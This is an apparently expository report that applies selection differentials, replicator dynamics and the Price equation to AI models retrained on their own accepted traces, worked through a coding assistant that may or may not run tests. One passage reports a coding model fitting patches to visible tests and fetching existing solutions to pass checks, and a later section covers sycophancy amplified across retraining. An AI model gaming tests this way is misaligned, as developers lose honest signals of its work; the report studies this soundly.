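# Selection differentials and replicator dynamics in models retrained on their own accepted traces

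## How a model comes to be trained on its own accepted work

In filtered self-training, a developer deploys an AI model, records some of what it does, discards the records that users or an automatic check rejected, and trains the next model on the rest. The developer then deploys that model and repeats the cycle. Any of the model's habits can become more or less common along the way, including habits that nobody at the company was watching. Evolutionary biology has long had tools for describing this kind of change. The Price equation splits the change in the average value of a trait in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else, and replicator dynamics describe how the shares of competing variants change over time. Both can be applied to retrained models if the population is defined carefully.

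A recurring example in this report is a coding assistant, a language model that edits a programmer's files and runs commands. It sometimes runs the project's tests before it replies and sometimes replies without running them. The question is whether its successor will run the tests more often.

### One round

A *trace* is the record of one session or attempt by the model, including its reasoning, actions and output. A behavior's *share* is the fraction of traces that show it. If the model runs the tests in 600 of 1,000 traces, test-running has a share of 60%.

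Only some traces reach the developer. Under a policy in force since 24 April 2026, GitHub trains on Copilot sessions, including outputs that users accepted or modified, from individual plans unless the user has opted out, but not from business or enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, from 2025, similarly covers consumer chats and coding sessions if the user allows it, but excludes commercial use and deleted conversations.

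The logged traces then pass through a *filter*, which decides which of them enter training. It can be a test suite, a judge model, a fixed rule or the users themselves, though users seldom say what they think. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team collected 125,528 sessions between a coding assistant and the company's own senior engineers, and had a judge model rate the engineers' replies. Excluding messages that only set the task, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. A filter that kept only praised traces would therefore keep very few, so someone has to decide how to treat the traces that users didn't judge. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the models behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each new generation, Meta rebuilt a training set from recent user traffic, selecting replies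 partly by the predicted chance that the user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up.

A behavior's *acceptance rate* is the fraction of the model's traces with that behavior that pass the filter, counting unlogged traces as not passing. The *average acceptance rate* is the same fraction for all the model's traces.

The last step is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on a smaller set of examples, here the accepted traces. It adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that the text of those traces becomes more probable. This completes one *round* of deployment, filtering and retraining. Meta's rounds took weeks or months, whereas *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the code editor Cursor can ship a new version of its Composer model every five hours. Cursor's loop is related to filtered self-training,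 but it also learns from rejected work, which filtered self-training discards. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified scheme for Cursor's autocomplete model, in which the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion.

### Frequent among the accepted traces

Suppose users accept 500 of the assistant's 1,000 traces. A developer opens the accepted ones, sees a test run in most of them, and expects the next model to run tests more. That expectation may be quite wrong. Here are three ways the same 500 acceptances could have come about:

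| Accepted, of the 600 with a test run | Accepted, of the 400 without | Share of test-running among accepted traces |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (50%) | 200 (50%) | 60%, same as before filtering |
| 360 (60%) | 140 (35%) | 72%, higher |
| 270 (45%) | 230 (57.5%) | 54%, lower |

In every row, most accepted traces contain a test run. In the top row, test runs were just as common among the rejected traces, so the filter did not select for or against them. In the bottom row, they were more common among the rejected traces, so the filter selected against them. Distinguishing the rows requires looking at the rejected traces.

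Real agents show the same thing. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked at six models working on the same 500 software issues and recorded whether each attempt wrote a new test file, a behavior closely related to running the tests. Kimi K2 Thinking did so in 97.5% of the issues it solved and 97.8% of those it failed to solve. With solving as the filter, training on Kimi's accepted traces would therefore not favor test-writing. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests in 84.9% of solved and 79.7% of unsolved issues, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner in 92.3% and 82.5%, so the same filter would mildly favor test-writing in those two models.

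A behavior can be common among accepted traces even though selection reduces its share. The Qwen Team tagged suspicious behaviors in the traces of one of its coding models and compared how often traces with each behavior passed the tests. Fitting the patch to the visible tests appeared in 30% of traces. Those traces passed 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall, so the behavior would still appear in about a quarter of the passing traces. Fetching an existing solution appeared in only 4.3% of traces, but those passed 72.3% of the time. Someone skimming the passing traces would probably worry about the first behavior, although selection favors the second.

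A behavior grows through filtered self-training when its acceptance rate is above average and training carries that advantage into the next model. If users like test runs but the fine-tuning is too slight to shift the habit, the next model won't run tests more often. Training can also shift a habit for reasons unrelated to the filter, and that change needs a separate explanation.

### Five generations of planners

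Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration of the loop so far in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*. They gave Qwen3 4B, a small language model, 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains. Blocksworld involves rearranging stacks of blocks, Rovers involves scheduling robot errands on Mars, and Sokoban involves pushing boxes onto targets in a walled grid. A checking program stood in for the users and accepted only traces whose plan worked. The researchers pooled the valid traces with those of all earlier generations and kept at most one per task, choosing the shortest plan and breaking ties by the least reasoning text. They fine-tuned the next generation on that pool and repeated the process until they had five generations, training a separate line of models for each domain. They ran the whole experiment three times, and the table gives the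 average number of tasks solved.

| Domain | Base model | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Gain over base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 154.0 | 196% |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 205.6 | 401% |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 96.6 | 196% |

The percentages are large partly because the base model was poor, and even the fifth generation failed at most tasks. Still, the models improved at more than formatting. In Blocksworld, the base model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, and the fifth generation found many of up to 35. Every generation attempted the same 1,000 tasks, so some of them had already appeared in the training data with solutions. But memorization can't explain all of the improvement, because the fifth Blocksworld generation was trained on 356 traces, one per task, and solved fewer than half that many tasks.

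Corrêa and colleagues repeated the Blocksworld run without curation, and the fifth generation solved 79.3 tasks instead of 154.0. The model therefore gained about 27 tasks from training on all its own work, mistakes included, compared with about 102 when the work was curated. They attribute the uncurated gain to factors such as a better grasp of the language that describes the tasks. The comparison is somewhat rough because the uncurated run used 4,017 traces and the curated run used 356, but the filter clearly helped, since the curated run improved more with far less data.

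Planning puzzles are close to the easiest case because the filter checks exactly what the researchers measure, so every accepted trace solves its task. User reactions are a much less reliable filter. When the Qwen Team fine-tuned on its engineers' sessions and left out the stretches that had drawn negative feedback, the average score on three coding benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. Dropping whole sessions that had failed or that the user had abandoned brought no significant gain either.

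### A reward that nobody wrote down

Corrêa and colleagues also prove that this kind of training is reinforcement learning under another name. Reinforcement learning normally starts from a reward, a number that scores each attempt. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples N attempts and moves the weights in the direction

(1/N) Σ Rᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a task, yᵢ the trace the model produced for it, π(yᵢ | xᵢ) the probability the model gives to that trace, and Rᵢ the reward. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises the quantity after it fastest. Now let the reward be 1 for a valid trace and 0 for any other. Every invalid trace drops out of the sum, which leaves only the valid ones, N₊ of them. Fine-tuning on the valid traces follows the very same sum, divided by N₊ instead of N. The two methods therefore push the weights in the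 same direction and differ only in the length of the step, by the factor N₊/N. For the base model in Blocksworld that factor is about one twentieth.

The match holds strictly only for traces sampled from the current model. Jain points out that in Cursor's loop, a single update makes the samples a *previous* model's samples. Corrêa and colleagues correct for this by weighting each older trace by its probability under the old model divided by its probability under the current one, so traces that the old model was more likely to produce count for more. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows a weaker but related result, that fine-tuning on filtered data raises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. The bound is exact only while the model still matches the one that produced the data.

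The experiment also differs from the theorem in a small but relevant way. The proof uses a reward for validity alone, while the experiment also had a rule that preferred short plans, which in effect rewarded brevity.

When the loop uses a checking program and a written rule, anyone can work out what it rewards. Corrêa and colleagues worry about deployment, where users do the curating and the reward is only the sum of their choices. They warn that this reward could conflict with a model's safety training, and that a bias in the filter could build up over the generations. A developer may also run the loop unintentionally. Corrêa and colleagues note that the web text used to train GPT-3.5 already included GPT-3 outputs that people had chosen to post. They support these concerns by argument rather than experiment, since their puzzles had no users and they did not test what happens to safety training.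 With the coding assistant, if programmers in a hurry accept quick replies more readily, and running tests slows replies down, then the loop rewards skipping the tests even though no company document mentions this.

### Variants, survival and inheritance

Natural selection requires that members of a population differ, that their differences correlate with survival or reproduction, and that offspring resemble their parents. Retraining has a version of each. The assistant handles the same request differently on different tries, the filter accepts some kinds of trace more often than others, and fine-tuning makes the next model's traces resemble the accepted ones. *Price's equation made clear* divides evolutionary change into selection, which covers changes in frequency, and transmission, which covers all other changes. In retraining, acceptance is the selection step and training is the transmission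 step, and a kind of trace needs both to become more common.

That division does not require genes, and psychologists have applied it to single animals. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* treats one organism's alternative behaviors as members of a population, so food after a peck selects pecking over the pigeon's other possible behaviors. *Behavioral selection in structured populations* treats the individual as its own offspring, which is similar to the relationship between a model and its retrained successor.

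The analogy to a biological population is loose because a model is a single set of weights. The "population" is the distribution of the model's outputs over the requests it receives, so saying that 60% of the population runs the tests means that one model runs them 60% of the time. This population changes when the requests change, even without retraining. Later traces also have no particular parent, because fine-tuning blends all the accepted traces into the same weights. Examples of careful work in Python may therefore alter what the model does in Java.

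This makes inheritance the least certain part of the analogy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that this kind of training can quickly learn to mimic the distribution of the accepted data. If it always did so completely, a behavior's share in the next model would equal its share among the accepted traces. In Blocksworld, every trace in the first training set contained a working plan, but the model trained on them produced one for only about 11% of the tasks, no doubt partly because the traces came from the easier tasks.

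## How acceptance changes a behavior's share in one round

Suppose an early version of the coding assistant runs the tests in 200 of 1,000 traces. Users accept 120 of those 200 traces and 320 of the other 800, so 120 of the 440 accepted traces contain a test run. Filtering has raised the share of traces with a test run from 20% to 27.3% before any training.

The same count works with symbols. Let p be the behavior's share among all traces, a₁ the acceptance rate of traces that show it, and a₀ the acceptance rate of traces that don't. The average acceptance rate, ā, weights the two rates by how common each kind of trace is:

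ā = p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀ = 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.44

Out of N traces, p·a₁·N show the behavior and pass the filter, and ā·N pass in all. Dividing the first number by the second gives the behavior's share among accepted traces, p′:

p′ = p·a₁/ā = 0.20 × 0.60/0.44 = 0.273

The filter multiplies the behavior's share p by a₁/ā, its acceptance rate divided by the average acceptance rate. Its share among the accepted traces, p′, therefore exceeds p exactly when its acceptance rate is above average. p′ is not the behavior's share in the next model, which also depends on training.

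In evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones leave more copies, the same formula is called the discrete replicator equation. There, p is a strategy's share of the population and a₁ is its fitness, or average number of offspring. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the continuous-time version in 1978, in *Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. In it, a share x grows at the rate x(f − f̄), where f is the strategy's fitness and f̄ is the population's average. In both versions, a share of zero stays at zero, so a filter can make a rare habit common but can't supply one that the model never shows.

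### High acceptance rates that lose

It is tempting to look at a behavior's acceptance rate on its own and conclude that a high one means growth. Here are two behaviors that both start at 20%:

| Filter | Acceptance rate of the behavior | Average acceptance rate | Share before filtering | Share among accepted traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 95% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Strict | 5% | 3% | 20% | 33.3% |

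The lenient filter accepts 90% of traces with the first behavior, but that behavior's share still shrinks because the filter accepts an even larger fraction of the other traces. The strict filter rejects 95% of traces with the second behavior, yet that behavior makes up a third of the accepted traces. Strict filters do occur in practice. In the Blocksworld experiment, the checking program accepted about 5% of the base model's traces. A planning habit that worked 8% of the time would have looked like a failure to anyone reading the traces, but its share would have grown by half.

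When there are only two kinds of trace, with the behavior and without it, the behavior's acceptance rate is above average exactly when it is higher than the alternative's, since ā always lies between a₁ and a₀. With more kinds, a behavior can be accepted more often than one alternative and still be below average. Suppose the assistant runs the full test suite in 50% of traces, a single relevant test in 20% and nothing in 30%, and users accept these at rates of 60%, 45% and 30%. The average is 48%, so the share of traces that run a single test falls from 20% to 18.75%. A developer who compared running a single test only with running nothing would wrongly expect its share to rise.

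### The size of the shift

The selection differential, S, is the behavior's share among accepted traces minus its share among all traces. Subtracting p from p′ gives

S = p′ − p = p(a₁ − ā)/ā

Replacing the ā in the bracket by its definition turns a₁ − ā into (1 − p)(a₁ − a₀), so

S = p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀)/ā

For the assistant this is 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.20/0.44 = 0.073, the 7.3 percentage points found by counting.

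The factor p(1 − p) measures how much the traces vary in whether they show the behavior. It peaks at 0.25 when half of them show it and is zero when all or none do, because the traces then don't differ in the behavior being selected. If the filter accepts 60% of traces with the behavior and 40% of those without it, a behavior at 50% gains 10 percentage points in one round, while a behavior at 1% gains only about half a point.

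The Qwen Team's figures for its coding model show that a behavior can have a large advantage and still barely change its share in the first round if it is uncommon. The gap in pass rates, a₁ − a₀, was about +13 points for fetching an existing solution and −12 points for fitting the patch to the visible tests. But fitting was about seven times as common as fetching, so S comes to −4.2 points for fitting and only +0.9 points for fetching.

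The rest of the formula, (a₁ − a₀)/ā, is the gap between the two acceptance rates divided by the average rate, so a 20-point gap produces a larger S under a strict filter. When a fifth of all traces include test runs and users accept 95% of those traces and 75% of the others, S is 4 points. If they accept 25% and 5% instead, S is 36 points, and traces with test runs make up more than half of the accepted ones. Multiplying both rates by the same number does not change S, so a developer who discards half of the accepted traces at random gets a smaller training set with the same S on average.

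The reason is easiest to see in odds, the share with the behavior divided by the share without it. The accepted share with the behavior is p·a₁/ā and the accepted share without it is (1 − p)·a₀/ā. When one divides them, ā cancels:

p′/(1 − p′) = [p/(1 − p)] × (a₁/a₀)

Each round of filtering multiplies the odds of test-running by a₁/a₀, which is 1.5 here. If each new model reproduced the accepted share perfectly, and users kept accepting each kind of trace at the same rate, test-running would rise from 20% to 27.3%, 36.0%, 45.8%, 55.9% and 65.5% over five rounds. The steps grow until the share is near one half and then shrink, as p(1 − p) does. Both assumptions are strong, so these figures are estimates of what selection could do if nothing interfered with it.

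### The Price equation

Everything so far concerns behaviors that a trace either shows or doesn't. Many habits, such as the length of an answer or the number of files the assistant edits, vary by degree, and training can change them in ways unrelated to the filter. The Price equation covers both differences of degree and these other changes.

Price (1970) presented the equation in *Selection and Covariance*, a note about gene frequencies, but also applied it to students whose chances of passing a course vary with their IQ. The students who pass correspond to accepted traces. If the course does not change IQs, the association between IQ and passing gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter and those who complete it. If the course does change IQs, the formula needs another term.

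To derive the equation, number the traces and let qᵢ be the weight of trace i, which is 1/N if all N traces count equally. Let zᵢ be its value for some trait, such as its length in words. Let wᵢ be its relative acceptance rate, the acceptance rate of traces of its kind divided by ā. The average of w over all traces is 1. Filtering changes the weight of trace i from qᵢ to qᵢwᵢ. Finally, let zᵢ′ be the trait value in whatever part of the new model's output descends from trace i, and let Δzᵢ = zᵢ′ − zᵢ. The change in the mean trait from the old model to the new one is then

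Δz̄ = Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ′ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ, the mean trait among accepted traces, splits this into two parts:

Δz̄ = (Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ) + Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

In the notation of averages, the bracket is E(wz) − E(z). Since E(w) = 1, that equals E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the definition of the covariance of w and z, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. The remaining sum is the average of w·Δz. So

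Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

*Price's equation made clear* calls Cov(w, z) the selection term and E(w·Δz) the transmission term.

The derivation refers to descent, but a retrained model's sessions have no individual parents. The usual form of the equation assumes a definite parent for each offspring, a restriction that *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* discusses. However, Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, allows a descendant to have several ancestors, each with a fraction of the credit, and says the assignment can even be arbitrary. The simplest choice here is to treat all accepted traces as equal parents of everything the new model does. The transmission term then reduces to the new model's mean minus the mean among accepted traces, and a developer can measure both means without tracing ancestry.

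For a yes/no behavior, let z be 1 for traces that show it and 0 for the rest. The mean of z is p, and the mean of wz is p·a₁/ā, which is p′. The selection term is therefore p′ − p, the same S as before. Animal breeders derived the same quantity in a different way. Frank explains that their selection differential is the mean trait value of the animals chosen for breeding, weighted by how much they breed, minus the mean for the whole herd, and that they multiply it by heritability to predict the offspring.

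### Answer length

Now take a trait with degrees. Suppose 1,000 answers come in three lengths, and users prefer short ones:

| Length | Answers | Acceptance rate | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| 400 words | 300 | 40% | 120 |
| 800 words | 200 | 30% | 60 |

The mean length is 380 words among all answers and 325 among the 480 accepted ones, so the selection term is −55 words. If the retrained model then writes answers averaging 350 words, the total change is −30 and the transmission term is +25. Retraining has then reversed nearly half of the reduction from selection. Looking only at the drop from 380 to 350 would therefore underestimate how strongly users favor short answers.

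Selection can also leave the mean unchanged. Suppose a quarter of the answers have 200 words, half have 400 and a quarter have 600, and users accept 60% of the middle group but only 20% of each of the others. The mean is 400 words before and after filtering, so S is zero, even though the middle group grows from 50% of the answers to 75%. The equation is still correct, but length is the wrong trait to use for z. Frank points out that z can be any measurement, including a squared deviation. If z is the squared distance from 400 words, its mean falls by half, so S is no longer zero.

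### Why the acceptance rate itself goes up

One more choice of trait gives a result about the filter. Let z be the acceptance rate of each kind of trace. Since w is that rate divided by ā, the selection term becomes

Cov(a/ā, a) = Var(a)/ā

where Var(a) is the variance of acceptance rates across traces. For the assistant, Var(a) = 0.20 × 0.80 × (0.60 − 0.40)² = 0.0064, and dividing by 0.44 gives 0.0145. Selection alone would raise the average acceptance rate from 0.44 to 0.4545. A direct count agrees: 27.3% of traces at a rate of 0.60 and 72.7% at 0.40 average 0.4545.

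A variance can't be negative, so selection never lowers the average acceptance rate, provided that the acceptance rate of each kind of trace stays fixed. The average rises even if users accept traces because the replies are quick or sound confident. A higher acceptance rate from one version to the next is therefore evidence that the retraining loop is working, but not that the model is producing better work.

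The rule is related to Ronald Fisher's 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection, which equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. In *Can language evolution lead to change for the worse?*, Jäger derives the theorem from the Price equation by using fitness as the trait, and notes that it covers only the part of the change due to selection. The equation's transmission term can cancel that part if offspring are worse copies, or if they are perfect copies but the environment has changed. Populations therefore don't always get fitter, though the theorem, taken literally, seems to imply that they do.

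Jäger illustrates the second possibility with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In a population of cooperators the average payoff is 2. A lone defector gets 3 and leaves more offspring, so defectors take over. The average payoff drops to 1, even though selection favored the fitter type at every step. In retraining, the equivalent would be users who accept a habit while it is rare and tire of it once every reply has it.

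The variance rule also depends on what counts as a kind of trace. Jäger stresses that the modeler chooses the groups, and that different choices divide the same total change differently between selection and transmission. Suppose a developer treats every single trace as its own kind. Each then has an acceptance rate of either 1 or 0, the variance is 0.44 × 0.56, and the rule predicts that the average acceptance rate will rise by 0.56, to 100%. This is correct but useless, because it means only that every accepted trace passed. Transmission then offsets most of the gain. In Blocksworld, with traces grouped this way, selection contributed about +95 points to the success rate in the first round and transmission about −89, for a net gain of just under 6. The two terms are informative only if the groups are habits that a model could plausibly pass on, such as running the tests.

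### From traces to learning algorithms

In *The nature of selection*, published two decades after his death, Price (1995) hoped for a theory of selection that would reach well beyond genetics, and compared his hopes with the way Ralph Hartley's concept of information had helped Claude Shannon build communication theory. Filtered self-training combines two kinds of selection that Price distinguished: subset selection, as when a college admits ten of a hundred applicants, and Darwinian selection, in which the selected items have offspring.

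The extension to machine learning is recent. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, rewrites the equation as

Δθ = M·f + b + ξ

Here θ is whatever the algorithm adjusts, and the "force" f is the slope of performance against θ. The "metric" M rescales that slope, b collects changes from other sources, such as the momentum some optimizers carry over from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. A covariance equals a variance times a regression slope (the slope of the best-fitting straight line), so Cov(w, θ) in Price's form becomes M·f. For the yes/no behavior, M is p(1 − p), f is (a₁ − a₀)/ā, and their product is exactly S. Frank presents natural selection, Bayesian updating, Newton's method and stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, as special cases that differ in how they obtain M, f and b.

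Filtered self-training involves two of these processes at once, selection and gradient descent, and one notation describes both. But Frank says explicitly that the law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It provides no way to convert a change in billions of weights into a change in how often the assistant runs the tests, and that conversion is the hard part of the problem.

In a much simpler setting, the analogy with biology is exact. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) studies a loop in which a model based on counts of short word sequences generates text, and the next model fits its counts to a corpus containing that text. If the model counts only single tokens and generated text replaces the whole corpus each time, the loop is the Wright–Fisher model, the standard description of gene frequencies drifting by chance. That version has no filter, so every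 token has the same relative acceptance rate and S is zero on average, but the shares still change.

### Whether an identity can explain anything

The derivation of the Price equation only rearranged definitions and used no facts about users, models or training. The equation therefore holds for any data, including data from a loop that nobody understands. Several biologists regard that as a fatal weakness. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called the equation a tautology in their 2011 book *SuperCooperators*, and the economist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that the way to win is to score one more goal than your opponent.

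Defenders of the equation accept that it is a tautology. Frank himself called it a mathematical tautology in 1995, and says that it solves no problem that other methods can't. *Price's equation made clear* answers the football joke by saying that the advice depends on who is asking, since a child who has never seen the game needs to hear that the point is to score more goals than the other side. Similarly, the developer who expected retraining to produce more test runs because most accepted traces contained one had misunderstood what selection is, and the definition of S was enough to correct the mistake without an experiment.

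The selection term can be written as a slope times a variance, but the slope is not necessarily the effect of the trait on fitness, although people often read it that way. *The Generalized Price Equation* (van Veelen, 2024) shows that there is one such equation for each statistical model of how fitness depends on the trait. All of these equations are identities, but their slopes usually differ. In the answer-length example, a straight line fitted to the acceptance rates, weighted by the number of answers, falls by 5 points per 100 extra words. A curve with a squared term fits the three rates perfectly, and its coefficient on length is −17.5 points per 100 words. Both reproduce the selection term of −55 words exactly, so the identity can't be used to decide which of them describes the users. A developer who wants to know what would happen to 1,000-word answers has to choose a model on statistical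 grounds.

*Price's equation made clear* answers that slope times variance gives the correct amount of selection even if the straight line fits poorly. That is right, and van Veelen doesn't deny it. The two sides disagree because one uses the equation to measure how much selection occurred, while the other uses it to explain why, which requires a model that fits the data. The disagreement about curvature mostly disappears for a behavior that a trace either shows or doesn't. A straight line always fits two points, and van Veelen finds that his equations for different powers of the trait no longer differ when the trait can only be 0 or 1.

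Small samples can mislead even then. In van Veelen's smallest example, one of two parents carries a certain gene and has both offspring. The equation describes this population exactly, but that doesn't show that the gene helps. Similarly, S is exact for a batch of accepted traces but may predict the next batch poorly.

*The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* reports that Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that his equation was less useful than he had thought, because it didn't distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population. The formula for S has the same limitation. A behavior at 20% with acceptance rates of 60% and 40% has an S of 7.3 points. So does a behavior at 50% with rates of 53.6% and 40%, although users favor it much less. Reporting S without p, a₁ and a₀ therefore mixes users' preferences with how often the model already shows the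 behavior.

The other standing complaint is that the equation covers only one round, which biologists call a lack of dynamic sufficiency. In the answer-length example, this round's mean and selection term don't determine the next round's selection term, which depends on the whole new distribution of lengths. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* explains that, in general, following the mean requires an equation for the covariance, and that equation contains still higher moments, the averages of higher powers of the trait. Frank replies that sufficiency is a property of the assumptions, not of the equation. The odds rule supports his point, since it works for any number of rounds only because it assumes fixed acceptance rates and perfect transmission.

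*Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on Van Veelen's work, notes that his alternative method, like the older regression version, does not predict the outcome of selection, which one has to specify in advance.

A forecast of the next model's share therefore requires knowing how much of S carries over in training and what else training changes. For the assistant, S is 7.3 points. If all of it carries over and training changes nothing else, the next model runs the tests in 27.3% of traces. If half carries over, the figure is 23.6%. If half carries over and training also lowers the rate by 5 points for some unrelated reason, the figure is 18.6%, and the behavior has become rarer even though users preferred it.

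## Whether training carries the advantage forward

The last of those forecasts, 18.6%, needed two numbers besides S. *Retention*, written h, is the fraction of the selection differential that appears in the retrained model, and it was one half. *Training bias*, written b, is the change in share that training would cause even if S were zero, and it was −5 points. Together they give a working rule for the change in share from one model to the next:

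Δp = h·S + b

The Price equation divides the same change into S and the transmission term. Setting their sum equal to h·S + b gives

transmission = b − (1 − h)·S

In the example, the transmission term is −5 − 3.6, or −8.6 points. It combines the part of the users' preference that training failed to absorb (3.6 points) with a change that would have happened anyway (5 points). Training longer might reduce the first but need not help with the second.

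A behavior becomes more common when h·S is greater than −b. If b is zero, any positive S is enough, as long as some of it carries over. With h at one half and b at −5 points, S must exceed 10 points for the behavior to become more common. If b is positive, a behavior can spread even when the filter selects against it.

Animal breeders use nearly the same rule, the breeder's equation R = h²S, where R is the offspring's mean minus the whole herd's and h² is heritability. (The square is a convention; their h² corresponds to h in this report.) Suppose a herd averages 20 litres of milk a day, the cows chosen for breeding average 25, and their daughters average 22. Ignoring the bulls, S is 5, R is 2 and heritability is 0.4. But if better feed would have brought the daughters of an unselected herd to 21, selection produced only one of the two litres, and heritability is 0.2.

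Retraining has the same ambiguity, because one round gives one value of Δp, which can't determine both retention (h) and training bias (b). Training a second model on a random sample of traces helps isolate b, because the selection differential (S) is then zero on average and any change is training bias. The uncurated Blocksworld run came close to this control, since nothing in it selected for working plans, so its modest gain counts as training bias. In the first curated round, S was about 95 points and the gain was just under 6, so retention was at most about 6% unless training bias was negative.

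Any change in share can be written as h·S + b for some h and b, so the rule is predictive only if the h and b measured in one round still hold in the next. This has to be checked in a real retraining loop.

### Mixing in other data

A developer may not want to train on accepted traces alone, because models trained repeatedly on model-written text can lose quality and variety, a problem called model collapse. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adding real data prevented model collapse.

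Suppose a fraction m of the training data is accepted traces and the rest is reference data, in which the behavior has share q. If the new model reproduces the share in its training data, that share is

m(p + S) + (1 − m)q

Subtracting p gives the change:

Δp = m·S + (1 − m)(q − p)

So h = m and b = (1 − m)(q − p). The reference data dilute the selection differential and pull the share toward q.

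For the coding assistant, p is 0.20 and S is 0.073. If half of the training data is recorded sessions of human programmers, and 12% of those sessions include a test run, then h·S is about 0.036 and b is 0.5 × (0.12 − 0.20) = −0.04, so the share falls to 0.196. The next model runs tests slightly less often, even though users prefer test runs and the filter favors them. With these numbers, the share rises only if accepted traces make up more than 52% of the training data.

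If the developer keeps repeating this round with the same mix and the same acceptance rates, the share settles near 19%, where selection adds about 3.5 percentage points a round and the reference data subtract the same amount. If the programmers run tests in 20% of their sessions instead of 12%, b starts at zero and the share rises to 23.6% in the first round. As the assistant's share climbs further above 20%, the reference data lower it by more each round, and it settles near 29%. Without the reference data, it would have kept climbing toward 100%.

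A habit that never appears in the reference data is less likely to persist. When it is rare, each round multiplies its share by roughly m·a₁/a₀. With acceptance rates of 60% and 40%, this factor is 1.5m, so the habit dies out unless accepted traces make up more than two thirds of the training data.

This assumes the reference data are examples of the same task. If they are clearly different, such as encyclopedia articles, the model can learn a separate behavior for each kind of text, and the pull may be much weaker than the formula implies.

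### Old traces, fresh starts and short training

Suppose the assistant's developer pools each round's accepted traces with the earlier ones, as in the Blocksworld experiment, and that the batches are equal in size and each model copies its pool exactly. After the first round, the model runs the tests in 27.3% of traces. In the second round, it runs them in 36.0% of the newly accepted traces, but those make up only half of the pool, so the next model runs them in 31.6%. The older half does not lower the share below 27.3%, because the current model was trained on those traces and has the same share. In round t, h is 1/t and b is zero, so pooling slows selection but does not reverse it.

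The starting point of the fine-tuning also matters. Suppose training moves the model a fraction k of the way from the share it starts with to the share in the training data. A developer who continues from the current model starts at p, so h = k and b = 0. A developer who goes back to the original base model, whose share was p₀, gets

Δp = k·S + (1 − k)(p₀ − p)

Restarting from the base model follows the mixing formula again, with the base model in place of the reference data. Suppose the behavior's rate is 20% in the base model, 40% in the current model, and 50% in the accepted traces, with k = 0.6. Continuing from the current model raises the rate from 40% to 46%, whereas restarting from the base model with the same data gives 38%, which is below the current model's rate.

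Stopping the fine-tuning early lowers k. This slows selection in a model that continues from its predecessor. In a restarted model, it also strengthens the pull toward the base. Real training won't move every habit by the same fraction, so k is a rough description at best.

Roe and colleagues have the best evidence on restarting. They gave each model one of seven traits by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples. The traits included sycophancy, superstitious optimism ("lucky") and a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"). They then trained each new model on its predecessor's unfiltered outputs and had a judge model score the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's score.

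When every cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly held steady or faded. In the experiments that trained on free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification, and these exceptions did not hold up under small changes. "Lucky" grew in a run with 24 initial examples but faded with 26, and none of ten reruns with new random seeds reproduced the growth. Larger samples gave steadier results. With 250 or 1,000 outputs per cycle, the "bliss" score stayed roughly level, as expected if more data brought k closer to 1.

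Continuing from the previous model gave a different result, but the training method also differed. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Roe and colleagues always preferred the latest model's response and rejected the initial model's. "Lucky" and "bliss" then usually rose from cycle to cycle, sometimes to an extreme. Restarting removed the effect except in one configuration, where the scores stopped rising after the second cycle. DPO can push a model beyond the preferred examples, which amounts to a retention above 1. Filtered self-training lacks that push, so the DPO result is a concern mainly for loops like Cursor's that also learn from rejections.

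### What training favors when nothing is filtered

In Roe's unfiltered runs, S was zero on average, so any change came from training bias. Much of that bias may come from the learner, which picks up some patterns more readily than others.

Cognitive scientists study this with *iterated learning*, in which each learner in a chain learns from the previous learner's output and then produces the data for the next. Suppose two rules could explain the data, and every learner starts out finding rule A slightly more plausible than rule B. One batch of data in ten fits both rules equally well, and a learner that gets such a batch always picks A, however slight its preference. A chain that starts with B has a 10% chance of switching to A in each generation and never switches back, so after ten generations about 65% of such chains have switched.

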